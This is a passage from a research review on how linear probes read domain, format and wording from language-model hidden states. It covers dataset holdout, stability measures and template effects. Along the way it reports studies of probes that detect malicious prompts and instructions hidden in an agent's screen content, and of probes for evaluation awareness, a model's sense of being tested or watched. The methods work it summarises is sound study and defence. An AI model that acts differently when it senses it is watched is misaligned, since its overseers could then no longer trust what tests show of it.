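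Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes for malicious prompts by holding out whole datasets, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. In the other three models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop also varied between datasets. Accuracy on one fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had no training prompts from it, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

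Fomin also found that a probe could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered the malicious-prompt probe's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This is a milder form of the problem with residuals. The directions that separate datasets partly overlap with those that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, so removing the dataset directions also removes some of the information that distinguishes malicious prompts.

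Hipolito Garcia and colleagues applied their MMLU-trained classifier to five other datasets. This was close to a held-out-dataset test for domain, but they scored only the answers of the models the classifier selected. Their GSM8K results suggest that it mislabelled many questions. It was meant to send mathematics questions to a version of Phi-3-mini tuned for mathematics, which alone answered 40.0% of GSM8K questions correctly. When the classifier chose the model, accuracy was 56.0%. If both figures are for the same questions and settings, the classifier sent at least 16% of these plain mathematics problems to a different model, and so must have given them some other label.

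A held-out dataset can make a probe look better or worse than it is. A probe may pass because the new dataset has the same accidental clues as the old ones. For example, if most medical datasets are multiple choice and most mathematics datasets are not, a probe that detects answer options will do well on a new dataset from either field. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tested whether models trained on other datasets relied on shortcuts found in the question-answering dataset SQuAD. With two exceptions, they relied on these shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did.

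A probe may also fail on a new dataset because content varies within a domain. Schuler and Schuler's classifiers transferred poorly to held-out studies, but they note that different mutations can change the skull in different ways. Likewise, EU legislation and American case law share little vocabulary, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other even if it had learned only legal content.

### Crossing domains with formats

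Every domain needs to appear in every format, so that layout isn't a clue to the domain. A script can often reformat multiple-choice questions by deleting the options or replacing "Answer:" with "A:". Only questions that depend on their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following", need rewriting. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite the prompts in every domain, so that its style doesn't become another clue. Someone should also check the output. In Devbunova's first version, some rewritten questions contained their own answers, and the standard probe labelled 55–70% of them as evaluation, compared with 94–95% after the answers were removed.

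The simplest experiment trains on two combinations and tests on the other two:

| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Law | train | test |
| Medicine | test | train |

A probe that relies on domain will get most of the test prompts right, while one that relies on format will get nearly all of them wrong, putting its accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing. Devbunova's standard probe similarly got 94.5% of the rewritten messages wrong. The result shows which property the probe relies on when both fit the training data. It doesn't show whether a probe can identify domain when format is no longer a clue, and testing that requires training on all four combinations.

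A moderate correlation between domain and format in the training data may do little harm to a probe. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences with four labelled properties, one of which was domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They varied how strongly two properties were correlated in the training data, for example science and positive sentiment. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, linear probes identified the properties about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. With two equally common domains and two equally common formats, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that 75% of the law prompts and 25% of the medical prompts are multiple choice. However, real prompts vary in many more ways than these sentences do.

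Mueller and colleagues add that if two properties always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions. In theory, a couple of counterexamples are enough to separate them, so even a small batch of free-text law questions is worth adding to a collection that has none.

### Matching length and staying within one dataset

Length needs separate treatment, because a long legal scenario is still longer than an algebra problem after the template changes. Devbunova sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin. Before matching, the median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Applied to domains, this method would keep an equal number of prompts from each domain in every bin. For example, if the bin for 200 to 300 characters held 400 mathematics questions and 50 law questions, 50 of each would remain.

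Matching can mean discarding a lot of data. Schuler and Schuler had 5,814 scans, but only 924 remained after they balanced mutants and controls by study, strain, life phase and sex. They then trained a classifier on the matched variables alone and confirmed that it performed at chance. The same check would work for prompts, with a classifier trained only on length, number of options and template.

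Staying within one dataset takes less work, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend it for future work on reasoning types. Two examples suggest how much it can change a result. Schuler and Schuler's network separated mutants from controls with an AUROC of 0.927 overall, but only 0.729 among studies that contributed both mutants and controls. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a similar pattern in probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. One probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on a benchmark whose seen and unseen texts came from different periods. It scored 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had trained on part of a dataset, with the rest used as the unseen texts.

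MMLU is the obvious dataset for comparing domains, since Hipolito Garcia and colleagues gave its questions the same template in every domain. The questions can still differ in length and in the exams they came from. Braun's standard for a fair comparison is that nobody should be able to tell from the text alone which group an item belongs to. Law and medicine can't meet this standard, because the text is what makes a question legal or medical. A weaker test that would work is to replace every noun, verb and adjective with a placeholder, keep the punctuation, layout and function words, and train a text classifier on what remains. If the classifier can still predict the domain, the two sets differ in more than subject matter.

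Researchers could write new questions that pass this check. Braun's example is GSM1k, a set of mathematics problems commissioned to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of solution steps and answer size. Generating matched legal and medical questions with the template method of Abdelwahab and colleagues would take less work than commissioning them, since the method produced between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of their four concepts.

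## What it means for a representation to be stable under rephrasing

A probe can pass every check for dataset and format and still fail when someone words the same question differently. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues concluded that their traces are "largely invariant to prompt style changes". The strength of this conclusion depends on how they changed the prompts and what they compared afterwards. Studies of stability differ widely on both.

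### Rewording, new templates and new datasets

Researchers use "robustness to prompt variation" for three different changes:

| Change | Version of "Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit?" | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Is my landlord allowed to hang on to my deposit? | vocabulary, register, often length |
| New template | Q: Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit? A: | layout, usually the last token |
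| New dataset | a different legal question, from another collection | all of these, and the question itself |

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes lexical, morphological and syntactic rewordings, among others. Replacing *tenant* with *renter* is a lexical change, and rearranging the sentence is a syntactic one. Rewordings also differ in how closely they preserve the original request. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of prompts that tell a language model how to grade text, three people rated whether each pair of reworded prompts required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the paper counts as highly equivalent, though some rewordings may have altered the task slightly.

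Small shifts in meaning matter less for domain than for most labels. "Can a landlord never keep a tenant's deposit?" has a different answer from the original, but it is still about law. It is more useful to distinguish rewordings that keep the domain's typical words from those that don't. A probe that classifies "Can a renter's deposit stay with the landlord?" as law may only be responding to the word *landlord*. "He won't give me my money back now I've moved out. Is that allowed?" is a harder test because it contains almost no legal vocabulary.

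A new template keeps the question's wording but usually changes the final token. Its effect on the hidden states is easy to detect. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) put 1,000 examples from each of 31 tasks into ten formats and collected the final hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B. Using states compressed from 4,096 numbers to 100, a classifier identified the format with at least 98% accuracy on every task. Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question changes more than the format, because the options of a medical question contain medical words.

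A signal can survive a change of dataset but fail when questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers, then trained probes to identify which version a hidden state came from. In four of the models, probes trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored an AUROC of at least 0.99 on MMLU questions. On reworded TruthfulQA questions, the scores for all five models fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

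Zolfaghari takes the fall as a sign that the signal depends on surface phrasing. But it would be odd if swapping a few words did more damage than changing the whole dataset. The fall could instead come from a difference between models, since Zolfaghari warns that the rewording test may have used models fine-tuned with different settings because the original computing environment was lost. Such a difference could have a large effect, because in a control experiment in the same paper, probes could distinguish two fine-tuned versions of a model almost perfectly even when their training data had nothing to do with honesty. The scores were also nearly the same for word substitutions as for translating the question into another language and back, whereas damage from wording should grow with the amount of rewording. Scoring the original questions on the same fine-tuned models would show whether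 the rewording or the models caused the fall.

### Four measures of stability

We write h(q, t) for the last-token state of question q in version t at some layer, where a version is a wording or a template. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different states, so any useful measure of stability has to tolerate some change.

The least demanding test is whether the trace, the standard deviation of a hidden state's coordinates, is about the same for h(q, A) and h(q, B). Because the trace depends almost entirely on the vector's length, two states can pass this test while pointing in unrelated directions.

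Comparing the vectors themselves takes direction into account, usually through the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| × |h′|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It needs a baseline, because the states of unrelated prompts can also be similar. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average cosine between different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.8 between two wordings of a prompt would therefore be well above the baseline in the Llama model but no higher than average in the Pythia model.

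Some researchers use the straight-line distance |h − h′| instead. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) measured it halfway through Llama-2-13b-chat and found that the rewording the model did worst on tended to be relatively far from the original question. The distance also tends to grow with depth because the hidden-state vectors get longer, so raw distances are a poor way to compare layers.

Relative distance builds the baseline into the measure:

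R = average |h(q, A) − h(q, B)| / average |h(q, A) − h(r, A)|

Here q and r are questions from different domains. If R is below 1, rephrasing a question moves its state less than switching to a question from another domain. R can be misleadingly low because questions from different domains also differ in length and other ways, which increases the denominator. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) used a stricter comparison, pairing each query with a nearly identically worded one about a different entity. Rewordings of the original query were still closer to it than the paired query was. A similar test for domain could compare the landlord question with "Can a kidney keep a calcium deposit?"

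Without matched pairs, one can use the silhouette score, as *LASA* (2026) does in a study of safety across languages. For a state x, let a be its average distance to the other states in its group, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other group:

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is positive when x lies closer to its own group than to any other group. *LASA* scores the same states twice, once grouped by language and once by meaning. Scoring prompts grouped by domain and then by template would show which grouping is tighter.

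*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares neighbours rather than distances. For each original sentence, it finds the nearest neighbour and checks how that neighbour ranks among the paraphrases, then does the same in reverse. The score is close to 1 if the neighbours coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The score doesn't change if the hidden states of all the paraphrases are shifted by the same vector, rotated together or scaled by the same factor, so a high score means that the sentences keep their arrangement even if every state has moved.

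Of the four measures, only probe transfer tests for the domain alone. It involves training a probe on questions in version A, then comparing its accuracy on unseen questions in version A and version B. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, borrowed this idea from neuroscience under the name cross-condition generalization. The models in their study had to detect when the hidden rule of a simple game had switched. Zeng and Wang report transfer separately from ordinary decoding accuracy, because a probe trained on all conditions together may succeed even where a probe trained on some of them fails on the rest.

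A parallelism score compares the direction that separates two classes under different conditions. For domains, let d(t) be the average hidden state for law prompts minus the average for medicine prompts in template t. The score for templates A and B is cos(d(A), d(B)), and 1 means that the same direction separates the domains in both templates. The score needs a baseline. In *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the baseline is the similarity between directions for different concepts in one template. Directions for the same concept in different templates were much more similar than directions for different concepts in one template.

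### One set of states, four verdicts

The measures can disagree completely. In an invented example, one law question and one medical question each appear in two templates, and each of the four prompts has a hidden state with four coordinates. Changing the domain flips the signs of the first two coordinates, and changing the template flips the signs of the last two.

| Domain | Template | State | Trace |
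|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A | (2, −2, 3, −3) | 2.55 |
| Law | B | (2, −2, −3, 3) | 2.55 |
| Medicine | A | (−2, 2, 3, −3) | 2.55 |
| Medicine | B | (−2, 2, −3, 3) | 2.55 |

Each state's coordinates have mean 0 and their squares sum to 26, so every trace is √(26/4) = 2.55. The dot product of the two law states is 4 + 4 − 9 − 9 = −10, so their cosine is −10/26 = −0.38. For law and medicine in template A, the signs reverse and the cosine is +0.38. Switching templates moves a state by √(6² + 6²) = 8.49, while switching domains moves it by √(4² + 4²) = 5.66.

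| Measure | Result | Stable across templates? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal traces | 2.55 for all four states | yes |
| Similar vectors | cosine −0.38 between templates, +0.38 between domains | no |
| Relative distance | R = 8.49 / 5.66 = 1.5 | no |
| Probe transfer | 100% in template B after training on template A | yes |

The silhouette score is also higher for grouping by template (0.39) than for grouping by domain (−0.07). Yet the domain is easy to recover. In template A, the law and medicine states differ only in their first two coordinates, so a probe trained on them has weights proportional to (1, −1, 0, 0). This probe scores the law question 4 and the medical question −4 in both templates, because changing the template moves the states a long way but at right angles to the direction that separates the domains.

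The traces, by contrast, are equal across templates and also equal across domains. They are perfectly stable and carry no information about the domain.

A probe can also fail when the vectors are similar. Suppose the states in template A are (10, 0.5) for law and (10, −0.5) for medicine, and template B adds 2 to the second coordinate, giving (10, 2.5) and (10, 1.5). The cosine between the two versions of each question is 0.98. A probe trained on template A puts its cut-off at 0 on the second coordinate, so in template B it labels both questions "law" and is right half the time. The parallelism score is still 1 because the template shifted both states equally, and the AUROC within template B is also 1 because law still scores higher than medicine. A study of transfer should therefore report accuracy with the original cut-off as well as AUROC.

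Someone who retrained the probe on template B would put the cut-off at 2 and get every question right. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failed transfer may be a fault of the probe. Haller and colleagues therefore trained and tested their probes for true and false statements within each altered version of the data. Earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann had found that a trained probe did not carry over to negated statements. When Haller and colleagues retrained the same type of probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals, so the information was still there even though the old probe could not extract it.

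The right test depends on the purpose. A probe used to choose between models has to be fixed in advance, so it needs to transfer to new phrasings. Retraining the probe on each template is enough to find out whether a model distinguishes law from medicine in every template, but it does not show that the model represents the domain in the same way each time.

In real models, hidden states do seem to strongly reflect the template while also containing directions that work across templates. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers extract from prompts that demonstrate a task and add to the hidden states of other prompts to make the model perform it. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for producing antonyms were 73.8% accurate in the template they came from and averaged 74.4% over 56 pairings of different templates. Among tasks for which the vectors worked in their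 original template, switching templates made little difference, though the largest loss was 17.6 points, for translating English into Spanish.

Other signals carry over less reliably. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent sees while operating a computer. Each test held out one of 15 combinations of template and position. The average AUROC was 0.992 for visual attacks, but 0.768 and 0.787 for the two kinds of text-based attack, and individual results ranged from 0.233 to 1. Because results can vary this widely, a test on one new template is weak evidence, and a domain probe needs testing on many.

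### The test on twelve datasets

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of prompt style across their 12 datasets, using 16,711 medical, 12,383 mathematical and 11,712 legal prompts. The templates differ considerably, even within one domain. A CaseHOLD prompt asks the model to complete an excerpt from a court opinion, while the Supreme Court example is the opening of a decision.

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues plotted a trace for each dataset in Phi-3-mini, with one panel per domain. The traces varied up to layer 16 of 32, particularly in law, and then settled. In Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the templates did not affect the traces' general shape. They conclude that early layers are sensitive to the prompt and deeper layers maintain a representation of the domain.

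Each dataset has its own questions and its own template, so the test changes the template, the wording and the questions (the three things in the first table) all at once. If the traces still agree, the template alone probably has little effect on them, unless another change happened to cancel its effect. The test therefore supports a modest version of the claim, which is that in the second half of Phi-3-mini, the trace for a domain depends little on which of these datasets the prompts come from, and MMLU's layout alone can't be responsible for it.

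The division between early and deep layers is also plausible, because Acevedo and colleagues found that the representations of paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3 and high similarity in the central ones.

Because the template and the content changed together, nobody can tell which caused the variation in the early layers. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that some domains are more "context-sensitive", but the variety of the legal texts alone may explain it, as with the law traces in Llama2-7B.

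The larger problem is that they measured stability by the trace. As the example showed, traces can be equal even when the template moves the states further than the domain does. Traces can also converge for reasons unrelated to domain. Each block rescales its input, so the update it adds does not depend on the state's length. Suppose two states have lengths 1 and 1.5, and the later layers add to each perpendicular updates whose squared lengths sum to 99. The final lengths are √(1 + 99) = 10 and √(2.25 + 99) = 10.06, so the gap shrinks from 50% to 0.6%. This would make traces settle in the deeper layers whatever the prompts were about.

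To be evidence of a stable domain signal, traces must agree within a domain and stay apart between domains, because traces that agree for reasons unrelated to domain could also converge across domains. In Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, mathematics and medicine overlap, so agreement among the medical datasets in these models cannot reflect anything specific to medicine.

Direction may also behave differently from length in the last layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compared representations of the same questions in different languages and found that their cosine similarity rose to a plateau in the middle layers, then declined in the final ones. Translation changes a prompt much more than a new template does, but if templates have a similar effect, the traces could stay level while the vectors diverge in direction.

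Hipolito Garcia and colleagues judged stability by looking at the plots, but their data would allow firmer tests. They left out the chat template for some prompts at random, which comes close to changing only the template, but they did not plot those prompts separately. Comparing prompts with and without the chat template within each dataset would isolate its effect. The three MMLU pools also share one template, so if layout matters more than domain, the trace for MMLU law should lie closer to the trace for MMLU medicine than to the one for CaseHOLD.

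A permutation test could quantify the agreement within domains. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 datasets into three groups of four. If the traces are stable within domains and differ between them, the real grouping should have smaller within-group gaps than nearly all the others. The law datasets alone could produce that result, since 35 of the groupings keep them together and differ only in how they divide the other eight. Mathematics and medicine would need a separate test on those 35 groupings, and the real one would need the smallest within-group gaps to reach a p-value below 0.05.

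## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

The twelve datasets of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues differ in both their questions and their templates. Other researchers have since changed the words around a fixed text, or reworded the text while keeping its meaning. The experiments below measure how much of a hidden state depends on wording and how this changes with layer depth, though none of them labels prompts by domain.

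### Naming the template from the last layer

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports the oldest of these experiments, in which a classifier made of decision trees identified a prompt's format from LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden state. The formats differed only in details such as capital letters, separators, spacing and option numbering, for example "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE : … ANSWER : …". After training on 800 examples in each format, the classifier identified the format of unseen examples with at least 98% accuracy in every task, compared with 10% for guessing.

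Its input was the state's first 100 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. Format therefore contributed noticeably to that variation. But all the prompts for a task had the same instruction and worked examples, so few other things could vary. In a pool that mixed law with medicine, differences in subject would also take up some of those 100 directions, leaving fewer for format.

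The template can be identified from the last layer of Llama2-7B with 98% accuracy. So although the traces of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues settle in the deeper layers, the late layers of this model, one of the four they studied, do not discard the template.

The domain could still be readable in every template, because a strong template signal is not evidence of a weak domain signal. In the previous section's invented example, the domain set the first two coordinates and the template set the last two, so separate probes could recover both perfectly. Only a domain probe that failed in a new template would be evidence against the domain being readable in every template, and this experiment had no domain probe.

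Some of the 98% may come from what the model was about to answer. The last layer's state determines the next token, so formats that lead to different answers must differ there. Removing two colons from one format raised the model's accuracy at classifying stereotypes from 4.3% to 82.6%. Accuracy also tended to vary more between formats on tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart from just two components (a correlation of 0.42 with one worked example in the prompt and 0.56 with five).

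Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran nearly the same test on newer models. They wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Four were minimal, four assigned a persona, four concerned safety, four set an output format and four restricted the model to a subject area. They paired each prompt with the same 100 general queries. In 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, linear probes identified the kind of system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with about 21% for chance. However, if all 20 prompts appeared in both the training and the test data, as they would under ordinary cross-validation, a probe could succeed by learning to recognize each prompt, without learning what prompts of the same kind have in common.

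Usama and Chang also used centered kernel alignment to measure how much each prompt rearranged the hidden states. This measure compares two sets of vectors for the same tokens and equals 1 if one set is a shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other. They counted a layer as altered if adding the system prompt brought the measure below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997.

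| Kind of system prompt | Layers altered, average over 14 models |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

Safety prompts barely changed the arrangement in more than 90% of the layers, although the probes could identify the kind of prompt in every layer. Length does not explain this, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the personas. A question template could likewise change every state in an easily detectable way while leaving the prompts arranged as before. But the table doesn't show how large a question template's effect is, because the format prompts were instructions on how to write the answer, which is a bigger change than replacing "Answer:" with "A:".

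### Thirty-six wrappers around the same text

The most thorough experiment of this kind concerns evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure it without training a classifier. They average the hidden states of prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for prompts that describe real use, and check how well the resulting direction separates a different set of prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much the result depends on the announcement's wording. Noël wrote six texts announcing an evaluation and six describing deployment, combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers, and put each wrapper around the same task texts.

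A model's score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, measured on 400 items from an existing benchmark. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models under three of the wrappers. All three wrappers use the same evaluation text, in which an oversight team watches the session, and differ only in the deployment text.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
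|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| a model behind a production endpoint | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| a private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Depending on whether they chose the first text or the third, a researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows or shrinks with model size. Two published studies disagree in this way, and both their correlations lie within the range that Noël's 36 wrappers produced, −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were not just noise. When Noël computed them on separate halves of the 400 items, the two sets of 36 slopes correlated at 0.78.

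The directions also depended on the wrapper. Two directions computed from the same wrapper, using separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Pairs from different wrappers averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures are for mean-pooled states, where a long wrapper could dominate the average, but last-token states gave nearly the same result (0.98 and 0.35).

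The near-perfect agreement within a wrapper follows largely from the design. Split the hidden state for task text q in wrapper text w into three parts:

h(q, w) = a(q) + b(w) + c(q, w)

Here a depends only on the task, b only on the wrapper text, and c on the combination. Subtracting the state in deployment text D from the state in evaluation text E, and averaging over tasks, gives

direction = b(E) − b(D) + average of [c(q, E) − c(q, D)]

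The task part cancels, so if c is small, any set of tasks gives the same direction. Noël found that the direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In another researcher's published prompt sets, whose items differ in surface form, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

The average cosine of 0.37 between wrappers somewhat overstates their agreement, because many pairs share an evaluation or deployment text. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the deployment text. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two wrappers with no text in common, 0.59 for two with the same deployment text and 0.67 for two with the same evaluation text. Of the 630 possible pairs of the 36 wrappers, 450 share no text, 90 share the deployment text and 90 share the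 evaluation text, which gives a weighted average of 0.375.

The wrappers are not paraphrases, though Noël treats them as ways of framing one concept. The evaluation texts include a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a certification, and it would be reasonable for a model to represent being graded and being watched differently. Some of the disagreement between directions may therefore come from a difference in content, which would make it less alarming.

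Noël then divided the variance of the scores among its sources, using a method from psychology for measurements that depend on how they are taken. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8%. Much of the rest was interaction between model and wrapper, meaning that the ranking of the models changed with the wrapper. Agreement among the 36 rankings was 0.066 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. The median was 0.740 in simulated studies of the same size with real differences between models.

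The reliability of a comparison between models is

M / (M + MW/k + MI/n + R/(k × n))

where M is the variance between models, MW the model-by-wrapper interaction, MI the model-by-item interaction, R the remainder, k the number of wrappers and n the number of blocks of test items. With one wrapper, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because MW stays in the denominator, whereas unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. These values come from four models of one family, so they are rough. Across that family and two others, reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. In one of the additional families, OLMo-2, ten wrappers would be enough for the conventional standard of 0.80.

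Unreported details of the method had a large effect too. Noël scored the models with 12 implementations that all fit the published description but differed in choices such as whether to drop whitespace tokens before averaging. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, the newline characters in a prompt file alone reversed the sign of a main result.

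### The surface-form control

Noël also checked how much of the scores could come from the surface of the text. A classifier given only word counts separated the 400 scoring items with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. One class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so *choice* and *choices* point to the first, and *write* and *message* to the second. This result does not show that word counts beat the probe, because the word-count classifier, unlike the probe's direction, was trained on labelled items from the scoring set.

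A direction could score well while having nothing to do with evaluation. To measure how well, Noël took the materials of one published study, whose direction averages the differences between paired prompts, and reversed a random selection of the pairs. This removes the direction's meaning but keeps the rest of the method the same. The meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Part of the reason is that each score is the best of many layers, which lifts even a random direction above zero. The classes also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference. At a single layer, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60.

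### What carries over to domain probes

The low cosine between wrappers does not carry over, at least not directly. In Noël's experiment the wrapper supplies the label, so a new wrapper changes what the direction compares. In a domain experiment, the question supplies the label. Take a direction that runs from the average medical question to the average legal one, with all questions in template t:

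direction = average a(law) − average a(medicine) + average c(law, t) − average c(medicine, t)

Now b(t) cancels because it is the same for both domains. The template can still change the direction, but only through c, the part that depends on the template and question together. If c is small, different templates should give similar directions.

That argument fails when each domain has its own template. If all the law prompts use template T and all the medical prompts use template U, the direction also contains b(T) − b(U), and different templates would give a different direction, as a different wrapper did for Noël. The nine specialist datasets of Hipolito Garcia and colleagues partly have this problem, but their MMLU questions don't, because they use one template for all domains.

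The 0.8% doesn't transfer either. It describes how far a score distinguishes four models, which doesn't mean that templates account for the other 99.2% of a hidden state. But the problem behind it could affect any comparison between models. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found the domains less clearly separated in Llama2-7B than in the other three models. If models respond differently to templates, their order might change with another template, and testing more MMLU questions in the same template would not reveal this.

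The random-direction control would be easy to copy. One would keep the prompts, template and choice of layers, assign the domain labels at random, and measure the method's score. The word-count control is harder to interpret for domain, because a word that reveals the domain, such as *tenant*, is part of the subject rather than an incidental feature of the format, like *choice*.

### Paraphrased and scrambled sentences

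In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) changed the text itself, rather than the words around it as Noël did. They took 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words, written by one language model, and paired each with a paraphrase. A second model checked that the paraphrase kept details such as who did what to whom, quantities, times and negations. They also made a scrambled version of each sentence, with all its words in random order, and a word list, with only its content words and negations in random order.

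They then measured how far pairs of models agree about which sentences are alike. For each model, they computed the distance between the states of every two sentences (280,875 distances for 750 sentences), then correlated the ranks of these distances between the two models. The 16 models included older encoders such as BERT as well as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each sentence's state was the average over its tokens at the second-to-last layer. The table gives the agreement when one model received the original sentences and the other received the version shown. The landlord question illustrates the changes and is not one of their sentences.

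| Version given to the second model | Illustration | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Can a landlord keep a tenant's deposit? | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | Is my landlord allowed to hang on to my deposit? | 0.44 |
| Scrambled | a tenant's keep deposit Can landlord a | 0.22 |
| Word list | deposit landlord tenant keep | 0.21 |

Different models agree only moderately even on identical sentences, so 0.47 is the upper limit here. Paraphrasing the sentences preserved 94% of that agreement, while scrambling their words preserved less than half, even though the scrambled sentences contain all the original words and most paraphrases don't. This suggests that at this depth, the arrangement of sentences in the models' hidden states depends on much more than vocabulary.

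In the first layer, though, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals better than paraphrases did, and nearly as well as the originals agreed with each other. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers, and the gap widened through the middle of the network. Scrambling changes little in the first layer because an average over tokens doesn't depend on their order, and each token's vector still consists largely of its embedding. The widening gap is more informative, since it must come from attention between tokens in later layers.

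This result fits the idea that deeper layers are less sensitive to phrasing, but it is only weak evidence about domain. The measure uses the distances between all pairs of sentences, which depend mostly on things other than subject. Agreement can therefore fall a lot even when the subject stays the same. In a separate test, Wu and Khosla paired sentences that differed in negation, such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18, although both of these sentences are about cycling. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor", made almost no difference.

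Paraphrases also differ from one another in their hidden states. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences with the same meaning and compared the distances within each group across models. Agreement between models was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 they found for unrelated sentences. If the states had kept only the meaning, the remaining distances would have been noise and would not have matched across models. Wording therefore affects the hidden states in similar ways from one model to another.

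### Rewording the instruction

A template often contains an instruction, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied what happens when the instruction changes and the text stays the same. In one experiment they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and compared the last-token states. In terms of the earlier formula, with A and B for the two instructions, the change for story q is

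h(q, B) − h(q, A) = b(B) − b(A) + c(q, B) − c(q, A)

The first difference is a shift that is the same for every story, and the second depends on the story. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much of the squared change a single common shift could predict on new stories, and how much more they could predict by adding rotation, stretching and finally a small neural network. Across their six models, three of which also take images, the common shift explained more than any of the additions. It dominated in the early layers, while the additions mattered mostly in the middle and deep layers.

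This is encouraging for domain probes, because after a common shift the old probe needs at most a new cut-off. However, the shift depended partly on the content. When fitted on the stories and applied to short passages in various writing styles, it explained much less in the deeper layers. Fitting it on the passages and applying it to the stories worked better.

The rewording test used three paraphrases of the emotion question. For each paraphrase, the change in hidden states from the topic question to the paraphrase was fitted on some stories, then used to predict the hidden states under the original emotion question for other stories. The score is the share of the squared change that the prediction accounts for. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this score was close to the score for a change fitted on the original emotion question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which answered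 questions about the style of pictures, the two scores were close mainly in the deeper layers.

In these two models, deep states depended on what the instruction asked for and not much on how it was phrased. This is probably the best evidence in this group of experiments for a deep representation that survives rewording. However, it rests on three paraphrases per model, and the representation that survived was of a request ("name the emotion"), which determines the answer, whereas a question's domain does so only if the prompt asks for it.

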